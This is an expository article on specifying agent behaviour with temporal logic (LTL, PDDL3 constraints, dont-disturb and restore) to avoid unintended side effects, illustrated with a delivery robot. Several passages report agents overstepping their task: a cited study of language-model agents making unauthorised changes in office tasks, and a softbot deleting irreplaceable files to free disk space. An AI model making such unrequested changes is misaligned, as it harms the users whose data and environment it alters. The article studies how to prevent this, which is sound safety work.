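# Temporal-logic specifications of agent behaviour and the avoidance of side effects

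## Goal states, paths and side effects

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time, such as that a condition always holds or that every request eventually gets an answer. Philosophers studied these languages first, and computer scientists later used them to check hardware and software designs. They can also express requirements on an AI agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to carry out a task. Designers would like to express the requirement that an agent do its task without causing unintended side effects. For example, a household robot should fetch a cup without knocking over a lamp, even if nobody told it about the lamp.

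### What a goal leaves open

The simplest way to give an agent a task is to describe the state of the world in which the task is done. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions in advance, traditionally worked this way. A goal specified a set of acceptable final states, and any plan that ended in one of them was correct. For example, the goal "the parcel is in the office" leaves open both the facts it does not mention and how the agent reaches the final state. A designer can add facts to the goal, such as "and the vase is intact", but these constrain only the final state. A robot that blocks a fire exit for ten minutes and then clears it still satisfies a goal that requires the exit to be clear.

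Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the standard illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task. They suggested that the designer's objective should be closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment." *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a puzzle based on the same problem and calls for agents to have a general heuristic against side effects.

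Current systems also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models as tool-using agents on 201 simulated office tasks and counted changes that the user had not authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal. A check of the goal alone would have missed the changes in those successful runs. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks with clear instructions and a trap in the structure of the environment. Because some of the tasks contain traps by design, the rates are weak evidence of how often agents make unauthorised changes in ordinary use.

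### States, actions, paths and traces

To put conditions on the way an agent reaches its goal, one needs a model that contains the way. The usual model is a transition system, which the textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) introduces as a directed graph. The nodes are states, each one a description of the system at a single moment, such as the current colour of a traffic light. The edges are transitions from one state to another, and each edge carries the name of an action. Formally, a transition system is a tuple

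$$(S, Act, \to, I, AP, L)$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $Act$ the set of actions, $\to$ the relation that fixes which actions lead from which states to which others, and $I$ the set of possible starting states. $AP$ is a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "the vase is intact". The function $L$ assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it.

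A specification for the system can use only the propositions in $AP$, so the choice of $AP$ limits what it can express. The textbook's example is a vending machine with four states: waiting for payment, selecting, delivering soda and delivering beer. If $AP$ contains only "paid" and "drink", the soda and beer states get the same label, and no condition written with those propositions can distinguish them. That is fine for a customer who only wants a drink for her money. The textbook advises choosing propositions according to the characteristics of interest. A designer who thinks only about the task may therefore include no proposition about the vase.

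Several edges often leave the same state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses among its available actions. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Chance and other people also affect what happens, so a single policy may produce many different courses of events.

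One such course of events is a path (also "run" or "trajectory"): the sequence of states and actions $s_0\, a_1\, s_1\, a_2\, s_2 \ldots$ that the agent passes through. Terminology varies a little here. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, a lecture course, calls this sequence an execution and keeps "path" for the states alone. Replace each state by its label, drop the actions, and what remains is the trace:

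$$L(s_0)\; L(s_1)\; L(s_2) \ldots$$

By convention traces go on forever. If the agent finishes and nothing further happens, the last label simply repeats.

A trace contains much less information than the path it comes from. It omits facts outside the vocabulary. It also omits actions, so it does not show who or what caused a change. A condition on traces therefore cannot distinguish two paths with the same trace.

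### What counts as a side effect

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment "that is unnecessary for achieving its objective". In her examples, a robot carrying boxes breaks a vase that it could easily have gone around, and a cooking robot breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the omelette can't be made without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would also forbid the omelette, however high the reward for making one.

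A side effect is a change that the agent causes and that the task neither asked for nor required. Both "causes" and "required" are somewhat harder to define than they seem.

Whether a change was necessary depends on the whole transition system, not just the path taken. The broken vase was unnecessary because another path led to the goal without breaking it. Changes sometimes have to be judged together. Suppose that every path across the room breaks one of two vases. Neither breakage is necessary on its own, since some path avoids it, even though at least one vase must break.

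Other researchers define side effects differently. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, count any change caused by executing the plan that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Their definition deliberately includes harmless changes, such as breaking eggs when the goal mentions only the omelette. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider whether people want the effect. In their example, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians. If all roads to the destination have puddles, the splashing is unavoidable but still a side effect. Krakovna's definition would exclude this splashing because it is necessary for the task. That definition matches what a designer can reasonably demand of an agent that must also finish its task, but it can exclude effects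 that people find unacceptable.

Determining which changes an agent caused is harder still. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test suite in which agents move through a world of growing and dying cell patterns, notes that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and instead uses a heuristic measure suited to its game. In a small environment from Krakovna and colleagues, for example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, but the robot does not cause it and should not take the dish off the belt to prevent it. Identifying the agent's own effects requires comparing what happened with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

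Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for harm to others, and note that there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes. They still expect side effects to be negative on average, because the existing state of a room or an office tends to reflect what people want, and disrupting it moves it away from what they want.

### The frame problem

Ending every task with "and change nothing else" raises a difficulty that researchers in logic-based AI encountered in 1969, when they were trying to write formulas from which a program could work out the results of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the two rules do not imply that it is still blue, because neither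 excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

One can add the missing information as "frame axioms", which state, for example, that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. But because most actions leave most properties unchanged, $M$ actions and $N$ properties require almost $M \times N$ such axioms, or nearly a thousand for ten actions and a hundred properties. It would be simpler to state a default, that a property keeps its value unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding premises there never removes a conclusion, whereas a conclusion drawn by default must be withdrawn when an exception turns up. Researchers eventually found workable formalisms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

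People who write software specifications face the same problem. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter argued that many formal specifications are long and clumsy because their writers cannot express that a procedure "changes nothing else" unless otherwise stated. Amodei and colleagues mention the link to side effects in a footnote, as an intuition. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) more definitely describes avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and nobody can explicitly penalise all the bad ones.

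The technical frame problem closely resembles the problem of side effects, but solving the first does not solve the second. A solution to the frame problem lets a planner predict that a vase will stay intact unless something breaks it. If the route runs through the vase, the planner can predict the breakage perfectly and still have no reason to go around.

A philosophical version of the frame problem carries over more directly. In a deliberately silly example, the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor defined every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. "Nothing else changes" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has decided which properties count. Amodei and colleagues give the more realistic example of a spinning fan, which is a constant environment or a constantly changing one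 depending on how the designer represents it.

### The delivery example

A small example is enough to test ways of writing the requirement. A robot must carry a parcel to an office and can take one of three routes.

- The short route takes 2 steps and breaks a vase at step 1.
- The middle route takes 3 steps. At step 1 the robot closes a door, which anyone can reopen in one step.
- The long route takes 5 steps and changes nothing else.

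A person eats an apple at step 1, whatever the robot does. Like the eating of the sushi, this is an irreversible change that the robot does not cause and should not prevent.

The vocabulary has four propositions: *delivered*, *vase* (the vase is intact), *door* (the door is open) and *apple* (nobody has eaten the apple). After delivery the robot stays put, so the last label of each trace repeats forever. These are the three traces, with the propositions true at each time:

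| Time | Short route | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vase, door, apple | vase, door, apple | vase, door, apple |
| 1 | door | vase | vase, door |
| 2 | delivered, door | vase | vase, door |
| 3 | delivered, door | delivered, vase | vase, door |
| 4 | delivered, door | delivered, vase | vase, door |
| 5 and after | delivered, door | delivered, vase | delivered, vase, door |

The robot's position is part of the state but not of the vocabulary, so the long route has four identical labels in a row while the robot walks.

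The goal "delivered" requires only that the trace reach a label containing *delivered*. The short route reaches one at time 2, the middle route at time 3 and the long route at time 5, so all three satisfy the goal. Asking for speed as well makes matters worse because the fastest route goes through the vase.

By the definition above, the broken vase is a side effect because the robot causes it, it is not part of the goal, and the robot could complete the task without it by taking either of the other two routes. The closed door is a side effect for the same reasons, although most people would mind it far less. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity and reversibility, among other properties, and closing the door is mild and easily reversed, while breaking the vase is neither. Under a strict reading of "no side effects", the robot should take the long route. Someone in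 a hurry might sensibly accept the middle route, but nobody who cares about the vase would choose the short one.

At time 1 on the short route, *vase* and *apple* both disappear from the trace. Nothing in the trace shows that the robot caused the loss of the vase, while the apple is gone because someone ate it.

A designer who knows about the vase can write a rule about it. *SafeLife 1.0* notes that teaching an agent to avoid the side effects it tests for would be trivial if one penalised exactly those, but that in general there are too many side effects to enumerate. *Principles of Model Checking* lists a corresponding weakness of formal verification, which is that it checks only stated requirements. Klassen and colleagues explain that designers may leave requirements unstated because they do not realise that a side effect is possible, do not know all the facts that a machine-learned model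 contains, or expect the machine to fill in the obvious as another person would. Sometimes the model has no proposition for the harm, so nobody can rule it out directly.

The delivery example is easier than that, because the vocabulary already includes *vase*. A person or a learning procedure put that fact into the model, perhaps without intending to protect the vase. Given such a model, can a condition on paths pick out the right route even if the designer has not foreseen each harm?

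## Linear temporal logic: rules about a single path

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for conditions on a single path. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed its first version to prove programs correct. At the time, most definitions of correctness assumed a program that starts, computes an output and stops. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so its correctness depends on what it does while running. Pnueli argued that the usual notions of correctness came down to invariance, which means that something holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, which means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later. He adapted his operators from tense logic, an older logic of statements about past and future, and noted that his model of a changing system also covered programs that drive robots.

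### Formulas and their truth on a trace

LTL formulas combine the propositions of the vocabulary with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "implies" ($\to$) and four temporal operators:

- $X\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ holds at the next moment.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ holds now or at some later moment.
- $G\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment.
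- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before that.

Pnueli's paper has only $F$ and $G$, and later versions of the logic added the other two. Write $\sigma, i \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at time $i$ of the trace $\sigma$". The exact condition for "until" is then

$$\sigma,i \models \varphi\,U\,\psi \;\text{ if, for some } j \ge i,\;\; \sigma,j \models \psi \;\text{ and }\; \sigma,k \models \varphi \text{ for all } k \text{ with } i \le k < j.$$

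$F\varphi$ ("eventually") abbreviates $\mathit{true}\,U\,\varphi$, and $G\varphi$ ("always") abbreviates $\neg F\neg\varphi$. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. A system that can produce several paths satisfies the formula only when all of them do. This "for all paths" is implicit in LTL, but Pichon-Pharabod writes it as a symbol in front of the formula in *Hoare logic and Model checking*, a Cambridge lecture course.

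On the three delivery traces, some simple formulas come out as follows:

| Formula | Short route | Middle route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F\,\mathit{delivered}$ | true | true | true |
| $X\,\mathit{door}$ | true | false | true |
| $G\,\mathit{vase}$ | false | true | true |
| $\mathit{vase}\;U\;\mathit{delivered}$ | false | true | true |
| $G\,\mathit{vase} \land G\,\mathit{door} \land F\,\mathit{delivered}$ | false | false | true |
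| $G\,\mathit{apple}$ | false | false | false |

The formula $\mathit{vase}\;U\;\mathit{delivered}$ is true on a path if delivery happens at some time and the vase is intact at every earlier time. The middle route delivers at time 3, and the vase is intact at times 0, 1 and 2, so the formula is true. The short route delivers at time 2, but the vase is already gone at time 1, so the formula is false. Unlike $G\,\mathit{vase}$, this formula puts no condition on the vase after delivery, so a robot could satisfy it by handing over the parcel and then smashing the vase on its way out.

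Nested formulas are easiest to evaluate from the inside out. For example, $G(\neg\mathit{door} \to F\,\mathit{door})$ requires that whenever the door is shut, it is open again later. On the middle route, $F\,\mathit{door}$ is true at time 0, when the door is still open, and false from time 1 onwards. The door is shut at time 1, so the implication fails there and the whole formula is false. The other two routes satisfy the formula trivially. The middle route violates it even though anyone *could* reopen the door in one step, because the formula is evaluated only on what actually happens in the trace.

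### Tasks that end

Infinite traces suit a system that runs indefinitely, such as an operating system, better than a task that ends, such as a delivery. The delivery traces are infinite only because the last label repeats, which assumes that nothing happens after the parcel arrives. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the version of LTL that keeps the same syntax but uses finite traces. "Eventually" now means by the end, "always" means up to the end, and $X\varphi$ is true only if there is a next moment at which $\varphi$ holds. Every formula that begins with $X$ is therefore false at the last moment, even $X\,\mathit{true}$.

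A formula that works on infinite traces can fail on finite ones. Suppose a designer writes $G(\mathit{vase} \to X\,\mathit{vase})$, meaning that an intact vase stays intact. On the infinite traces, the middle and long routes satisfy the formula, as intended. But if each trace ends at delivery, the vase is intact at the last moment of the long route and there is no next moment, so $X\,\mathit{vase}$ is false and the careful robot violates the rule. Every finite trace that begins with an intact vase violates it. The designer can fix this by exempting the last moment or by writing $G\,\mathit{vase}$ instead.

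Other formulas remain satisfiable on finite traces but change their meaning. On infinite traces, $GF\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ keeps recurring, while $FG\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ always holds from some point on. If $\varphi$ is "the light is on", a light that blinks forever satisfies the first formula but not the second. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on finite traces both formulas mean only that $\varphi$ is true at the last moment. A designer who copies a rule such as "the fire exit is clear again and again" from the infinite setting therefore only requires the exit to be clear in the final state.

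De Giacomo and Vardi also express a whole planning problem in this logic, with the actions as extra propositions, and their encoding includes the frame axiom. For each action $A$ it reads

$$G\Big(X A \to \bigwedge_{p \,\notin\, \mathrm{Add}(A)\, \cup\, \mathrm{Del}(A)} (p \leftrightarrow X p)\Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Add}(A)$ and $\mathrm{Del}(A)$ are the propositions that $A$ makes true and false. In words, whenever the next action is $A$, every proposition outside those two lists keeps its value. This is "and nothing else changes" as a single LTL formula, but it only describes what actions do, and protecting the vase takes a further formula.

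### Path rules in planning

Bacchus and Kabanza brought such formulas into automated planning in a series of papers between 1996 and 2000. They replaced the goal state with a temporally extended goal, a formula that the whole sequence of states must satisfy. For example, the goal can require a robot to recharge its battery within three steps of lifting a heavy object.

A restricted form of the idea then entered PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe the change. In PDDL3 the goal applies to the whole trajectory instead of the last state alone, and a designer can write trajectory constraints with a fixed set of operators that do not nest. Three of them show the range:

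- `always` is LTL's $G$. A fragile block must never have anything on top of it.
- `sometime-before` fixes an order. The constraint `(sometime-before delivered scanned)` requires that whenever the parcel is delivered, somebody scanned it at a strictly earlier moment.
- `at-most-once` allows a condition to hold during a single unbroken stretch. An example on Planning.wiki, a reference site for planning languages, applies it to every lorry and every location, so that no lorry returns to a place it has left. A lorry that stays parked for ten steps has still been there only once.

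The last two have longer equivalents in LTL. "$a$ only after $b$" becomes $G\neg a \lor (\neg a\;U\;(b \land \neg a))$, and "$p$ at most once" becomes $G(p \to (G p \lor (p\;U\;G\neg p)))$.

Two of Gerevini and Long's design choices matter for side effects. First, they let a designer put constraints in the description of the domain as well as in the individual task. Domain constraints can express legal rules or operating procedures, which every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits. A rule about the vase can therefore apply to every errand the robot runs. Second, they restricted constraints to facts about states, although they saw value in constraints that mention actions. Under this restriction, a rule cannot take account of who broke the vase.

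Even the simplest constraint can make planning harder. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study plans in which one non-temporal condition must stay false at every step. A planner can discard states where the condition is true, but it still wastes effort on states from which the condition has become unavoidable. Their planner learns from its own search to recognise such states. In large-scale experiments, this and related techniques often did better than discarding only the states where the condition is true.

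### Safety and liveness

The formulas $G\,\mathit{vase}$ and $F\,\mathit{delivered}$ fail in different ways. The first two labels of the short route are enough to show that it violates $G\,\mathit{vase}$, whatever the robot does next. A finite beginning is called a bad prefix if every continuation of it violates the formula. A safety property is a condition for which every violating run starts with a bad prefix. *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences* (Geatti and Montanari, 2023) informally describes it as a condition that something bad never happens. Software can watch for violations of a safety property while the agent is running, because a finite part of the run is always enough to show one.

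$F\,\mathit{delivered}$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. However long the robot has gone without delivering the parcel, it might still deliver it at the next step, so no finite run shows that the parcel will never arrive. A robot that never moves satisfies the prohibition $G\,\mathit{vase}$, so a designer also needs a liveness property or a deadline.

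A deadline turns delivery into a safety property. PDDL3 can express "delivered by time 3" with its operator `within`, and any four labels without *delivered* form a bad prefix for it. $G\,\mathit{vase}$ rules out the short route, and the deadline rules out the long route, which takes five steps, so only the middle route remains. If the designer adds $G\,\mathit{door}$, no route remains.

Engineers use the word "safety" more broadly than logicians do. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that safety-critical requirements in industry also include reaching a target, which logicians would class as liveness.

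Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short. Let $P$ be any set of infinite traces.

1. Let $S$ contain every trace whose finite beginnings can all be continued to some trace in $P$. A trace outside $S$ has a beginning that nothing in $P$ continues, and this beginning is a bad prefix. So $S$ is a safety property, and it contains $P$.
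2. Let $L$ contain the traces in $P$ together with all traces outside $S$. Take any finite beginning. If some trace in $P$ continues it, that trace is in $L$. If none does, every continuation lies outside $S$ and is again in $L$. So $L$ is a liveness property.
3. A trace in both $S$ and $L$ must be in $P$, and every trace in $P$ is in both.

For $\mathit{vase}\;U\;\mathit{delivered}$, the safety part is "the vase does not break before delivery", and the liveness part can be $F\,\mathit{delivered}$. A robot that never delivers can still satisfy the safety part. The theorem covers every requirement that can be checked one trace at a time, including those that LTL cannot express. If "no side effects" is such a requirement, it consists of a list of forbidden beginnings and something that must eventually happen. The theorem does not cover requirements that compare several traces.

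### From a formula to an automaton

Checking formulas by hand works for three short traces. For anything larger, software translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one label at a time and ends up accepting or rejecting it. Two equivalences give the idea:

$$G\varphi \equiv \varphi \land XG\varphi \qquad\qquad F\varphi \equiv \varphi \lor XF\varphi$$

Each splits a formula into a condition on the present label and an obligation for the rest of the trace. Apply them to $G\,\mathit{vase} \land F\,\mathit{delivered}$. If the present label contains *vase* but not *delivered*, the obligation for the rest of the trace is the same formula again. If the label contains both, delivery is settled and only $G\,\mathit{vase}$ remains. If *vase* is missing, nothing can satisfy the formula any more. These three possible obligations become the three states of the automaton:

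| Current state | Label lacks *vase* | Label has *vase*, lacks *delivered* | Label has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Broken | Waiting | Done |
| Done (accepting) | Broken | Done | Done |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

On the short route, the automaton reads the label for time 0 and stays in Waiting. The label for time 1 lacks *vase*, so the automaton moves to Broken and stays there, despite the delivery at time 2. On the middle route, it stays in Waiting through time 2 and moves to Done at time 3. On the long route, it stays in Waiting through time 4 and moves to Done at time 5. It therefore accepts the middle and long routes. If a trace ends at delivery, it passes if the automaton stops in an accepting state. Infinite traces are judged by the Büchi condition, which requires the automaton to visit an accepting state infinitely often. This three-state automaton gives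 the same verdicts under both rules.

Pnueli already sketched how to use such machines to check a system with finitely many states. One automaton accepts exactly the system's executions, and a second, translated from the formula, accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. Every path of the system satisfies the formula if and only if the second automaton accepts every trace that the first accepts.

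Longer formulas can produce very large automata. De Giacomo and Vardi's construction takes its states from parts of the formula, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the formula's length. But these automata can track several obligations in parallel, and an ordinary automaton that does the same work may be exponentially larger. Tasks that end are easier to handle because software that computes a policy from a formula generally needs a deterministic automaton, one in which each state has exactly one next state for each label. Every automaton on finite words has a deterministic equivalent, but some automata on infinite words do not. Geatti and Montanari give the example "$a$ occurs only finitely often".

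### What the final state leaves out

Suppose the robot takes the short route, breaks the vase, and puts an identical one in its place before it delivers the parcel. The final state satisfies "delivered and vase intact", so the goal-state planner accepts this plan. But *vase* is missing from part of the trace, so $G\,\mathit{vase}$ is false. If the model instead treats "break and replace the vase" as a single step, the trace records no moment without the vase, so every label contains *vase* and the formula is true.

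A final state can also hide the order of actions. An electrician who cuts the power before opening the panel leaves the house in the same condition as one who opens the panel first, but `sometime-before` distinguishes the two.

In other cases, repetition causes the harm. Sogokon and colleagues describe an oil drill whose pipes are damaged when the bit repeatedly sticks and comes free. Sticking once may be tolerable, so a rule that the bit must never stick would be too strict. The `at-most-once` rule fits better, and longer formulas can raise the limit to two or ten. The designer still has to choose the limit, because LTL provides no method for doing so.

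A goal state fails in these cases only because the state has no record of the past. The designer can add one by running the automaton alongside the environment and including its current state in the world state. The path rule then becomes the ordinary goal "the automaton is in Done", which a planner built for goal states can handle. With LTL, the designer does not have to invent such a record for each new rule.

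### Forbidding a named event

The formula $G\,\mathit{vase} \land F\,\mathit{delivered}$ follows a common pattern, "always safe and eventually done". Pichon-Pharabod uses this pattern for a puzzle about moving a goat, and Sogokon and colleagues use it for vehicles that must reach a destination without hitting anything. The formula's first half addresses side effects by forbidding a named event at every moment on every route, however fast the route is and whether or not the designer thought of it.

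How well this works in practice depends on whether people can define the event precisely. Sogokon and colleagues describe how Webster and colleagues tried to check an unmanned aircraft against the British Rules of the Air, which contain about 15,000 words of ordinary English. Webster's group formalised three short passages. One forbids an aircraft to taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission, which fits the pattern $G(\mathit{taxi} \to \mathit{permission})$. By contrast, drivers' duty to take "reasonable care" cannot be translated this way until somebody decides what counts as reasonable, and Sogokon and colleagues note that this depends on social norms that may change.

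If a designer cannot foresee every harm and tries to forbid all changes by putting $G$ in front of every proposition that is true at the start, the resulting formula may be impossible to satisfy. In the delivery example, the formula includes $G\,\mathit{apple}$, but the person eats the apple at time 1 whatever the robot does, so no route satisfies it, not even the long one.

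## Listing the facts that must not change

A designer who cannot keep every fact unchanged can list the facts that matter and forbid the agent to make them false. Weld and Etzioni (1994) developed this approach for planning agents in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which the First Law forbids robots to injure humans and takes priority over their duty to obey orders.

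They start from two cases. In the first, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the second, a "softbot" (a software agent that acts by issuing computer commands) told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of someone's documents, without first copying them to tape.

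Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to prevent such outcomes. A utility function, which ranks states of the world, could express how bad it is to lose a file, but the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one. With a general temporal logic, the agent could prove each action harmless before taking it. They called this approach elegant but computationally intractable, and judged the existing planners that accepted temporal goals too inefficient. They therefore allowed the designer only two kinds of constraint, both of which fit easily into an ordinary planner.

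The complaint about planners is now somewhat weaker. Baier and McIlraith's *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* translates temporal goals into classical planning problems. On standard benchmarks, this method consistently outperformed TLPlan, an earlier planner for such goals, often by orders of magnitude. Faster planners do not solve the separate problem of proving theorems in a general temporal logic.

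### Dont-disturb and restore

The two constraints are `dont-disturb`, for facts the agent must never make false, and `restore`, for facts it may make false temporarily. Both rely on the standard assumptions of classical planning: the agent knows the starting state completely, every action has predictable effects, and only the agent changes the world.

A `dont-disturb` constraint contains a sentence $C$, which may have variables. With shortened names, the constraint for the disk is

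$$\texttt{dont-disturb}(\mathit{taped}(f) \lor \mathit{exists}(f))$$

where $f$ stands for any file. To state the exact condition, let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the $j$-th of $n$ actions. Let $\theta$ be a substitution, which puts particular objects in place of the variables. A plan satisfies `dont-disturb`$(C)$ if, for every $\theta$ and every $j$ from 1 to $n$,

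$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

In words, every instance of $C$ that is true at the start is still true after each action.

The "if" means that the agent only has to preserve facts that already hold. Suppose the constraint protects the privacy of a user's files, and one of them is already public. The agent must not expose any others, but it does not have to hide that one. As a result, `dont-disturb` constraints can never contradict one another, because in a world that only the agent changes, it can satisfy them all by doing nothing. Weld and Etzioni note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of ordinary constraints on behaviour is consistent.

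One of their examples does not fit the definition. They claim that `dont-disturb`$(P(x) \land \neg P(x))$ forbids the agent from changing the truth value of any instance of $P$. Under the definition, this constraint requires nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. Two separate constraints, one for $P(x)$ and one for $\neg P(x)$, have the intended effect.

The second constraint, `restore`, covers tidiness, such as hanging up the phone, closing drawers and recompressing files. It applies only to the state in which the plan ends, and it depends on the goal, written $\gamma$ here because $G$ already means "always". A plan satisfies `restore`$(C)$ if, for every $\theta$,

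$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } \gamma \models \neg C\theta.$$

The final clause exempts facts that contradict the goal. If the user tells the agent to uncompress a file, the agent should not compress it again.

Weld and Etzioni rank `dont-disturb` above the goal and the goal above `restore`. The softbot should refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files, but it should carry out an order even if that means leaving a file uncompressed.

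### Repairing a dangerous plan

Their planner builds a plan by adding actions that achieve open subgoals. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would violate the constraint. For example, if the constraint is $P \lor Q$ and the effect makes $P$ false, a violation occurs exactly when $Q$ is also false.

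Suppose the planner considers deleting `paper.tex`, a file with no copy on tape. The effect is that the file no longer exists, which violates the constraint unless the file is on tape. The planner has four possible repairs:

- Disavow. If the effect was already true in the starting state, the action does no new damage and the planner may add it. But `paper.tex` exists at the start, so this repair is unavailable.
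- Confront. Some actions have a given effect only under some condition, and the planner can make sure that this condition is false when the agent acts. Deletion removes the file unconditionally, so this repair is unavailable too.
- Evade. The planner can make the other half of the constraint true. It adds the subgoal that `paper.tex` be on tape, and the plan becomes "copy the file to tape, then delete it".
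- Refuse. The planner leaves the deletion out and searches for another way to free space.

The planner can therefore evade or refuse, but it can evade only because the constraint contains an "or". If the designer had protected $\mathit{exists}(f)$ alone, the softbot could not delete any file that existed at the start, even one with ten backups.

Checking one action against one constraint is fast, taking time $O(ec)$, where $e$ is the number of facts the action changes and $c$ is the length of the constraint in a standard form. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting state. The effect on total search time is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves fewer plans to explore, which may speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan or may never halt. When an effect contains variables that the planner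 has not yet filled in, the check may be too strict and make the planner miss a safe plan, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

For `restore`, the planner first finds a plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then adds a cleanup goal for each mess, and skips a cleanup goal if every way to achieve it fails. Cleaning can make new messes, as when crumbs from the countertop fall on a clean floor, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too.

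Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this procedure can miss a tidy plan. In the delivery example, suppose the designer lists the vase only under `restore`. The first phase may choose the short route because it is quickest. The second phase then finds no way to mend the vase, even though the long route would have left it intact. The planner could revise its first choice, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, and they say this is partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

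### The two constraints in LTL

Weld and Etzioni did not write their constraints in LTL, but a translation follows from the definitions. Let $c$ be one instance of $C$, such as "`paper.tex` is on tape or exists". Then `dont-disturb`$(C)$ becomes the conjunction, over all instances $c$, of

$$c \to G\,c.$$

The formula is evaluated at time 0, so $c$ on the left refers to the starting state. This makes it weaker than $G\,c$, which fails whenever $c$ is false at the start. It is also weaker than $G(c \to X c)$, which protects every fact that ever becomes true and so would prevent the softbot from deleting a temporary file it had created.

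For `restore`$(C)$, each instance that the goal does not contradict becomes

$$c \to FG\,c.$$

This requires $c$ only in the plan's last state, both on finite traces and under the convention that the last state repeats forever. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* describes that convention as common in planning.

The first formula is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. An open drawer in the middle of a task does not show that the agent has violated the second formula, because the agent may still close the drawer.

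Adding a fourth option to the delivery example shows the difference between the constraints. In this option, the robot takes the middle route, delivers at time 3, and spends one more step reopening the door, so the labels from time 4 onwards contain *delivered*, *vase* and *door*.

| Constraint | Formula | Short | Middle | Middle, door reopened | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dont-disturb`(*vase*) | $\mathit{vase} \to G\,\mathit{vase}$ | false | true | true | true |
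| `dont-disturb`(*door*) | $\mathit{door} \to G\,\mathit{door}$ | true | false | false | true |
| `restore`(*door*) | $\mathit{door} \to FG\,\mathit{door}$ | true | false | true | true |
| `dont-disturb`(*apple*) | $\mathit{apple} \to G\,\mathit{apple}$ | false | false | false | false |
| `dont-disturb`(not *delivered*) | $\neg\mathit{delivered} \to G\,\neg\mathit{delivered}$ | false | false | false | false |

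A sensible designer would put the vase under `dont-disturb` and the door under `restore`. The robot can then take the long route, or save a step by taking the middle route and reopening the door. In the last row, the designer protects every fact in the starting state. One of those facts is that the parcel has not arrived, so `dont-disturb` forbids the robot from delivering it. Under `restore`, the constraint on that fact is dropped because the goal contradicts it.

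Joining the goal and all the constraints with "and" loses part of the priority order, because every conjunct is then equally binding. This works for `dont-disturb`, since a robot that finds no satisfying plan does nothing, but not for `restore`, where a single mess that the robot cannot clean up would make the whole formula false and block the task.

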